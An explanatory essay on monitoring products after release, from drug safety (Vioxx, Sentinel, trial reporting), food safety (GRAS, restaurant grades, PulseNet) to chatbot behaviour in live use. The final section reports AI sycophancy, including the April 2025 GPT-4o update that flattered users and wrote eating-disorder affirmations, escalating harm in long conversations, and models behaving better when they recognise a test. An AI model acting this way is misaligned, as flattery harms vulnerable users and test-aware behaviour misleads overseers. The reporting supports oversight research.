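Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. It was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. The results came in 2000. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen.

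Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it said protected the heart, as aspirin does. This was possible, because VIGOR had no placebo group, and a comparison between two drugs can't show which of them changed the risk. But naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, far more than anyone expected even of aspirin.

The article about VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three of the 20 heart attacks, all three of which had happened after a cutoff date for counting them. The FDA posted the full data on its website in February 2001, where any cardiologist could see them. But the FDA and Merck did not agree on new label wording about heart risks until April 2002. The agency had no power to order a label change or a new safety trial for a drug already on sale. It could only negotiate or try to withdraw the drug,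 which was a slow and drastic step.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after one of its own studies showed higher risks of heart attack and stroke, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many drug studies not begun, FDA says*. The study compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people to see whether it prevented colon polyps. Forty-six people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. By the time of the withdrawal, around 20 million Americans had taken the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, though their estimate relied on a good deal of extrapolation.

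By the end of 2000, the FDA and Merck had enough evidence of a possible danger from Vioxx to justify a large trial designed to measure heart risk, but nobody had completed one by 2004. Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib*, combined the randomised trials of Vioxx (rofecoxib) in the order in which their results became available. The trials available by the end of 2000 included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and people on Vioxx had about 2.3 times the risk of the others, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 4.3. The result did not clearly depend on whether the comparison was with naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. Merck disputed the analysis, and the wide range left the size of the risk uncertain.

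### Searching health records

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order companies to change labels and run safety studies after approval, a power it had lacked with Vioxx. The same law required the agency to build a system for searching the health records of at least 100 million people, which became Sentinel.

Sentinel leaves patient records with insurers and health systems, which each convert their data into a shared format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program that defines which patients to include, what counts as the harm and how long to follow people. Each record holder runs the program on its own computers and normally sends back only totals or other summary data, which the centre combines. Unlike a database of side-effect reports, Sentinel can count the people who took a drug and had no problem.

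In 2010, the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran as an alternative to warfarin, which doctors had prescribed since the 1950s. The agency soon received many reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran, more than with warfarin. An early search of the pilot version of Sentinel found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin. Doctors had probably reported bleeding less often with warfarin because they already expected it.

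That search made only limited adjustments for differences between the patients. The FDA later ran a more careful study of about 134,000 Medicare patients. Compared with warfarin, dabigatran increased major bleeding in the stomach and gut by 28% but reduced bleeding inside the skull by about two-thirds. Comparisons based on health records are less reliable than randomised trials because doctors choose who gets which drug and may give one of them to sicker patients. The records also exist largely for billing, so they capture hospital stays much better than symptoms such as prolonged dizziness.

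### How often do new risks appear?

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers every new drug and biological product that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. Of the 222 products, 32% later had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or an FDA safety communication. The 123 events included only 3 withdrawals, along with 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

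Doctors kept prescribing nearly all of these drugs, with better knowledge of the risks, so the figure doesn't show that the FDA should have rejected a third of them. The figure also depends on how hard anyone looked for harms, since it leaves out those that nobody noticed. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among biological products, psychiatric drugs and drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence such as a shrinking tumour.

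*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This count can't be compared directly with Downing and colleagues' because it includes routine additions to the label's list of warnings and precautions, which they left out. By their definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would qualify. Dying patients may reasonably accept more uncertainty in return for an earlier chance of treatment.

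Early approval depends on someone finishing the research afterwards. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a treatment for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although its own experts had objected that the safety data were limited. It ordered the manufacturer to run a further safety study of 300 patients, partly to measure the risk of liver damage. As of autumn 2025 only 21 had enrolled, Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug, and in April 2026 it proposed withdrawing its approval.

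Tavneos is probably an extreme case. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) summarises research that found companies had completed the follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. Delays are common, though. RAPS reports that 30% of open FDA-required studies were behind schedule in the 2023 fiscal year.

A completed study can also be uninformative. South Korea long required companies to follow patients after a drug's approval, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examines 24 of the resulting studies. None had a comparison group, so they could show how many patients fell ill but not whether the drug was responsible.

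### Do researchers publish their trial results?

The 2007 law also required companies and universities to publish the results of many trials, including unfavorable ones. Researchers had good reason to want this. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of those published appeared positive, because researchers had left many of the disappointing trials unpublished and presented others as successes.

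Publishing results can also expose a safety problem. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit by New York's attorney general and agreed to post its trial results online. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski used those results to combine 42 trials of the company's diabetes drug Avandia, and estimated that it raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the increased risk. Access to the data let outsiders identify a possible danger, but pooling small trials did not reliably show whether it was real.

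The 2007 law requires trial results to be posted on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year after researchers finish collecting data on the trial's main outcome. It exempts phase 1 trials and allows some delays, for example while a product awaits approval. Compliance was poor at first. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and August 2012 and probably fell under the law. Only 13.4% had reported within a year.

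It was often unclear which trials the law covered, so the government issued a detailed rule that took effect in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials due to report results under it by September 2019. Researchers had reported results on time for 40.9% of the trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. The FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by then, but DeVito and colleagues could not find any that it had imposed.

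After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, at 31.4%. This suggests that much of the problem is neglect. Academics gain little from writing up a failed trial, and some sponsors don't know about the duty or forget the deadline, according to lawyers who advise them and spoke to Al-Faruque (2026) for *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. But overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, which is what we would expect if companies deliberately held back a few results.

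Reporting has since improved somewhat. An independent tracking tool now puts the share of missing results at 21.5%, down from the 36.2% that DeVito and colleagues found, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). The FDA (2026) estimates 29.6%. The two figures differ partly because the agency still has to check each trial's files to confirm that the law applies. Results that arrived years late do not count as missing in either figure, so neither shows how many sponsors now meet the deadline.

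In March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials with results that appeared to be missing or incomplete. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting and had suggested the approach, expects the emails to bring in hundreds of results. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the agency should simply impose fines. Formal notices seem to work. UAEM, another campaign group, found that they usually led sponsors to comply, although this finding rests on only five notices. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices, dating back to 2021, and no fines. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

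## What has public information done for food safety?

Companies in the United States can sell most new foods, such as a new breakfast cereal, without running trials or getting the FDA's permission first. The law requires food to be safe, and the authorities enforce this mainly by inspecting factories and kitchens and by acting when people fall ill.

### Additives and the exemption from approval

Additives are the main exception. Under a 1958 law, a company that wants to use a new additive in food must first give the FDA evidence that it is safe and get approval for that use. But Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS), which made sense for ingredients like salt and vinegar.

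For nearly 70 years, companies have been able to decide for themselves that a new ingredient is safe and sell it without telling the FDA, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026). They can choose to notify the agency and have it review their reasoning, and they can ask it to stop if the review goes badly. Some products have stayed on the market after the FDA stopped evaluating them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

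In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest sold a lentil dish containing tara flour, a protein powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. About 390 people reported falling ill and 133 went to hospital, some with liver damage. Nobody had sent the FDA a notice about tara flour, so the agency did not start assessing it until people had fallen ill. The FDA never proved that the flour caused the illnesses, but in 2024 it concluded that the ingredient did not qualify for the exemption from premarket approval.

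In August 2026 the FDA proposed making the notices compulsory (*Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, 2026). Companies would still judge safety themselves and could start selling while the FDA reviewed the notice. For ingredients already in use, they could file a shorter report that initially left out the safety data, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). FDA officials confirmed in October that the exemption from approval would stay, as Sherman reports in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026).

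The proposal is open for comment until 9 December 2026. Companies would have to comply 18 months after a final rule took effect, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026), so even if the FDA decided quickly, they would not have to comply before the second half of 2028. The rule could also fail in court. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) mentions doubts about whether Congress gave the FDA the power to require notices.

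The Organic Consumers Association, a campaign group, wanted the FDA to approve each new ingredient and calls the proposal a huge disappointment. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, considers it an important step but says it lacks clear enforcement and leaves a gap for the thousands of chemicals already in food. CSPI supports a New York bill that would make companies disclose their safety evidence for these chemicals too. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in August.

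A compulsory notice would at least have let the FDA know that someone was selling tara flour, but staff would still have had to read the notice and act on it. The FDA long opposed compulsory notices because of the resources they would take.

### Control points in production

Much of the protection against bacteria comes from the way companies make food. In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury was preparing meals for NASA's astronauts and found that testing the finished meals could not guarantee they were safe. If one package in a thousand contains dangerous bacteria, a factory that opens and tests 60 packages has a 94% chance of finding none (0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.94), and it can't sell the packages it has opened.

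Pillsbury instead looked for the steps in production where it could remove a hazard or keep it out, and set a limit for each. This method became hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. In a dairy, one such step is pasteurisation, where the milk must stay at 72°C for at least 15 seconds. An instrument records the temperature, and a valve sends the milk back if it is too cool. Since the late 1990s, US regulators have required HACCP in seafood, meat and poultry plants, and a 2011 law extended similar duties to most other food factories. Inspectors can check the records, but customers rarely see them.

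### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, starting in January 1998. Inspectors began with 100 points and deducted points for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing their score. Each city in the county could decide whether to make the cards compulsory, and most did so within a year.

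*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that customers cared about restaurants' hygiene grades. Before the grade cards, revenue did not change with hygiene score. Once the cards were compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 between 1996 and the end of 1998, but most of that came from changes in the scoring rules. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points of the rise to compulsory cards.

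They then used California hospital records from 1995 to 1999 to see whether fewer people fell ill. They compared admissions for food-related illness with admissions for other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles and in the rest of the state, before and after the cards were introduced. In 1998, food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere. Using a statistical model, they estimated that compulsory cards reduced these admissions by 20%. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 such admissions a year.

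Few results have influenced thinking about disclosure more than this one, which Fung, Graham and Weil relied on when they praised restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, adopted grades after this result was published.

Ho and colleagues assumed the result was correct when they began planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They reproduced it, but when they extended the hospital records back to 1983, they found a different explanation. One of the largest *Salmonella* outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California and peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data begin. Investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and HACCP safety controls, and infections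 fell across the region for several years. Jin and Leslie were therefore comparing a city recovering from an outbreak with a state that had largely escaped it, and *Salmonella* made up 61% of the food-related admissions in their data.

In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, the rate of reported *Salmonella* infections fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had, but the estimated effect was about as large as the one for Los Angeles.

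The statistical model also had a mistake. It allowed for different trends in food-related and other digestive admissions in Los Angeles, but not in the rest of California, where one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this, the estimated effect shrank from about 27% to 18% in a comparison with the rest of the state, and disappeared in a comparison with the rest of Southern California.

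In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California. They agreed that Los Angeles had done no better than the rest of Southern California, and suggested that its grades might have improved hygiene in the surrounding counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, think this is unlikely. The egg outbreak is a much better explanation for the decline, which began in 1994, well before the grades. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, yet Jin and Leslie's method detects the full effect across all of Southern California in the first quarter of 1998.

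This doesn't prove that grades have no effect on health. Hospital admissions for food poisoning are rare and come in bursts, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Even in the corrected comparison with Southern California, the data for 1995 to 1999 are consistent with a true reduction of up to about 18%. The Seattle trial was a cleaner test, because the county introduced grades area by area in random order. Handan-Nader, Ho and a colleague reported in 2018 that the grades had no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or how restaurants handled food.

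Nobody in this dispute has challenged the finding that customers responded to the grades, but the grades may have been less informative than customers thought. Before the cards, inspection scores in Los Angeles followed a smooth curve. Afterwards the curve had a sharp spike at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think the most plausible reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

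The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Some had probably become cleaner, but an A is less useful for choosing between restaurants when most have one. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the nudge*, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, inspectors scored so inconsistently that a restaurant's grade was a poor guide to its next one, and disputes over grades took up time that inspectors could have spent on more serious hazards.

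Even an accurate restaurant grade would have done little against the *Salmonella* outbreak, because the eggs were contaminated before they reached the restaurants. An inspector could not see that eggs from the same supplier were making people ill in five counties.

### Tracing an outbreak with PulseNet

In 1993 an outbreak of the bacterium *E. coli* O157 made more than 700 Americans ill and killed four children. Experts concluded that officials could have stopped it sooner if all public health laboratories had used the same DNA fingerprinting tests and shared the results, according to FoodNavigator's *More than 270,000 illnesses avoided annually, claims PulseNet analysis* (2016). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several states set up PulseNet, a network of laboratories that use the same tests and share their results. It began in 1996 with ten laboratories and one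 kind of bacteria (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, *PulseNet*, 2001). The network now fingerprints more than 75,000 samples a year, according to *PulseNet: Entering the Age of Next-Generation Sequencing*.

Suppose a woman in Arizona has severe food poisoning. Her doctor sends a stool sample to a laboratory, which grows *Salmonella* from it and passes the bacteria to the state's public health laboratory. For PulseNet's first two decades, scientists there cut up the DNA with enzymes and recorded the pattern of fragments. Today they read the whole genome, which lets them tell apart strains that used to look identical, and upload the result to a national database that every laboratory in the network can search.

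Health officials can learn very little from one case of food poisoning. But if eight people in five states have almost identical bacteria within a few weeks, when one case would be normal, they probably ate the same thing. Officials interview them about what they ate in the days before they fell ill and look for foods that come up unusually often. If seven of the eight ate the same brand of peanut butter, investigators use invoices to trace it to the factory and test the product for the same strain. By then the company will usually recall the product voluntarily, but since 2011 the FDA has been able to order a recall if it won't.

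Officials often take three or four weeks after a patient falls ill to link the case to an outbreak, and people can go on eating the contaminated food in the meantime. Without shared data, though, officials might not notice the outbreak at all. PulseNet finds about 1,750 clusters of illness a year, about 250 of which involve more than one state, according to Food Safety News' *Researchers say PulseNet reaches far beyond outbreak control* (2016).

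### How much illness does PulseNet prevent?

States joined PulseNet at different times, and Scharff, Besser and colleagues (2016) used this as a natural experiment in *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet*, with data from 1994 to 2009. If the network works, illness should fall in states that have joined relative to states that haven't. Becker's Hospital Review outlines their two models in *CDC’s use of data to track foodborne illness outbreaks pays off big*. The "recall" model covered illnesses avoided because contaminated food left the shops sooner. The "process change" model covered indirect effects, such as companies and regulators changing how they make or inspect food after learning from an outbreak.

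| Illnesses avoided each year | *Salmonella* | *E. coli* | *Listeria* | Costs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through faster recalls | 16,994 | 2,819 | no estimate | $37 million |
| Through changes in practice | 266,522 | 9,489 | 56 | $507 million |

The researchers calculated the savings by multiplying the number of illnesses avoided by the average cost of medical bills and lost work for each kind of infection. They estimated that PulseNet cost public health agencies $7.3 million a year. More recent estimates put its running costs at $10 to 15 million a year, still well below the savings from recalls alone.

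The estimate for recalls is easier to believe because it concerns a specific product that people stopped eating. The other model accounts for more than 90% of the estimated illnesses avoided, and these are much harder to attribute to PulseNet. States that joined early may have had better health departments in other ways, which would make PulseNet look more effective than it is. A factory that improves after an outbreak in Minnesota also protects people in states that haven't joined, which would have the opposite effect.

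CDC's figures showed no significant fall in *Salmonella* infections between the late 1990s and 2010. With around a million cases a year, the estimate implies that there would have been about a quarter more without PulseNet. That could be true, but nobody can observe how many there would have been. The totals also include a large allowance for people who never see a doctor or give a sample.

CDC paid for the study, and at least two of its authors worked there. According to Ohio State University, where Scharff works, the team could not estimate what companies spent on fixing problems. It also put no value on early deaths. Including them would have raised the estimated benefits.

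In *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program* (2021), Brown, Allard and colleagues, economists and scientists at the FDA, studied the newer practice of putting whole bacterial genomes in a public database. They associated every 1,000 extra genomes with about six fewer illnesses a year for each type of bacteria. Their figure is far smaller partly because they counted only illnesses in recorded outbreaks from foods the FDA regulates.

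### Customers and investigators

The evidence for PulseNet is stronger than the evidence for restaurant grades, even if PulseNet's true benefit is only a small part of the published estimate. This is most likely because its data goes to people whose job is to act on it. A grade works only through customers' choices, whereas investigators who find a match in PulseNet can get the product withdrawn everywhere, which protects people who never hear about the outbreak.

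PulseNet also makes food companies more likely to be identified when their products make people ill. Before PulseNet, if a company's food had made two people ill in each of twenty states, probably no one, including the company, would have found out. Scharff and colleagues think the prospect of being identified gives companies a powerful incentive to prevent contamination.

Recalls still depend on customers to throw away the food in their kitchens. And PulseNet can detect an outbreak only after people fall ill with something that laboratories can match. Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were in American food for decades under the GRAS exemption. They raised the risk of heart disease, but laboratories can't trace a heart attack to the food that contributed to it. Only in 2015, after years of research, did the FDA decide that the oils no longer qualified for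 the exemption.

Laboratories can trace an infection without the food company's permission, because the bacteria are in the patient. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the evidence is in a conversation that usually only the user and the developer can see.

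## What do live conversations show that earlier tests miss?

Before releasing a language model, a developer scores its answers to questions its staff chose, but hundreds of millions of people then ask it whatever they like. Unlike a drug, which the FDA approves for particular diseases, a chatbot has more uses than its developer can list. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus for the company.

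### Long conversations and vulnerable users

Most automated tests score a single answer to a fixed question. In a real conversation, each reply depends on the earlier messages. A reassuring reply may be harmless once but dangerous when a chatbot repeats it, in slightly stronger terms, to someone who is losing touch with reality.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in conversations with simulated users. One language model played a person with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, who wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. It talked to nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, for up to ten exchanges each. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The team ran every combination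 of vulnerability, request and chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

Scores rose as the conversations went on, with higher scores being worse, and they rose fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Replies were less concerning when a mentally healthy simulated user made the same kinds of request. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of about 1.0, followed by GPT-5 at about 3.0. However, Claude models had also played the user and the judge. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9.

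The simulated users were instructed to provoke unsafe replies, so the scores don't measure how often real people receive them. Some of the rise over a conversation may reflect the simulated user's persistence. Clinicians who rated a sample of the exchanges agreed only moderately with the automated judge (a correlation of 0.49), but they agreed slightly less with one another (0.41).

Developers could run tests like this before release, which would close some of the gap between tests and use. But testers have to anticipate each kind of vulnerable user. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose their five vulnerabilities from what psychiatrists already knew about mental illness, and a new way of using chatbots might not fit any of them.

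### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from a real conversation may behave better in the test. The developer would then publish accurate test results that poorly predict how the model behaves with users.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised that it was part of an audit, and their human raters judged only 1% of the exchanges to be clearly artificial. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and many tests look much less like a real conversation than these did.

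Data from live conversations can reveal two problems that test results alone cannot. If a failure turns up more often in real conversations than in tests meant to resemble them, either the tests were unrealistic or the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

### Testing the model without the product

Wang and colleagues found an average accuracy gap of 3.4 percentage points between the API and the chat page, ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking.

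The largest gap on any one test was much bigger. That test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It used 100 posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. Each post had a rewritten version that reversed the moral position, so a model that sided with the writer both times was probably flattering them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28.4 percentage points more often on the chat page than through the API, and for one version of Gemini the gap was 19 points. These are extremes among 63 comparisons, and in a few of the others the chat page did better.

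Which product scored best could also depend on whether the test was run through the API or on the chat page. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the chat page (90.8% to 93.9%). The test had only 200 questions, so differences this small may partly be chance.

Wang and colleagues turned off the chatbots' memory and opened a new chat for every question, so their results leave out anything that builds up over a long conversation or months of use.

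### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI mistakenly released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Late in training, developers have a model answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main part of the score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

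OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and no real users, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the good test results against the staff's vague unease and decided to go ahead.

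The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI found that the model was also validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

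By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for roughly five days.

Real use exposed the problem very quickly, but the A/B test had also involved real users, and its results were misleading. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Live data reveals a harm only if someone measures something the harm would affect.

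This failure was also easy to spot and share, which helped bring it to light. A fault that affected only people in a crisis would probably have taken longer to come out, since few of them would post their conversations online.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for stopping a release even when the A/B test looked good. It also said it would let volunteers try some new versions first, announce small updates, and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

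The software developer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the second, longer one and compared it to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. The second explanation is unusually frank, but OpenAI chose what to include, and outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what the tests and the trial showed.

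### How many users show signs of a crisis?

Later that year, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares of users and messages below. The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used when the estimates came out.

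| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The figures also cover only one week, and the number of people involved over a year is probably much larger, because they won't be the same people every week.

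OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asking outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and searching ChatGPT's traffic for matching conversations. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's announcement does not give the system's error rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide, and that the system detects 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. It would then flag 1,500 users in a million, or 0.15%, and nearly half of them would be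 false alarms. The system will also miss people who never tell the chatbot what they are planning.

OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis that may change materially, and warns that later measurements may not be comparable. It does not appear to have published newer figures. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by 2026. If the share of users with signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, it would now be about 1.35 million people a week.

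OpenAI had just updated GPT-5 to handle these conversations better, and the announcement also compares the improvement in offline tests with the improvement in live traffic. In an automated test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of replies that fell short of the company's standard dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. In live traffic the reduction was 65%. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 94% in the test and about 80% in live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, it was 61% in the test and 65% in live traffic.

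The tests correctly showed that the model had improved, but in two of the three areas they overstated how much it had improved in use. This is partly expected because OpenAI deliberately filled the tests with conversations that the model was likely to get wrong. The company also defined what counts as a good reply, and even its clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of the replies they scored.

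OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Live data probably helps pre-release testing most by showing developers what to test for.

### How many users does it take to notice a change?

Suppose OpenAI releases an update and the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning rises from 0.15% to 0.20%. With 800 million weekly users, that is another 400,000 people a week. How many users would someone have to observe to detect the increase?

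The usual approach is to compare one group that has the old version with another that has the new one. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

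where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.0015 and 0.0020, *n* is about 110,000. The researchers would expect to find about 165 people with these signs in the first group and 220 in the second. With only 10,000 users in each group they would expect 15 and 20, and would detect the rise only about 13% of the time.

A group of 220,000 people is less than 0.03% of OpenAI's weekly users, but few outsiders could observe anywhere near that many. A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, published in November 2025, found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Even if every conversation had come from a different, typical user, only about 70 of those users would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week, far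 too few to tell whether the rate was changing.

The calculation also assumes that users are randomly assigned to versions. If an outsider instead compares one month with the next, the rate could rise because of a new school term, a news story or a different mix of users.

### What happened to the person afterwards?

A researcher with access to every conversation would still not know what happened to most users afterward. A user who stops replying may have called a friend, gone to sleep or come to harm. A rise in the number of people who mention suicide could be good news if people who used to tell nobody now tell a chatbot that directs them to a helpline.

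The records also can't show whether the chatbot caused what happened. People often turn to it because they are already in distress, so its users may include many who would have come to harm anyway. A developer could learn more by randomly assigning users to two versions of the chatbot and tracking what happens to each group. But it would need information from outside the conversations, such as the hospital records that Sentinel searches for the FDA. It would also need far more than 110,000 people in each group, because deaths are much rarer than worrying messages, and a study with too few people would miss them, just as drug trials miss rare side effects.

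American courts may soon have to consider what ChatGPT did to particular people. Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, according to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

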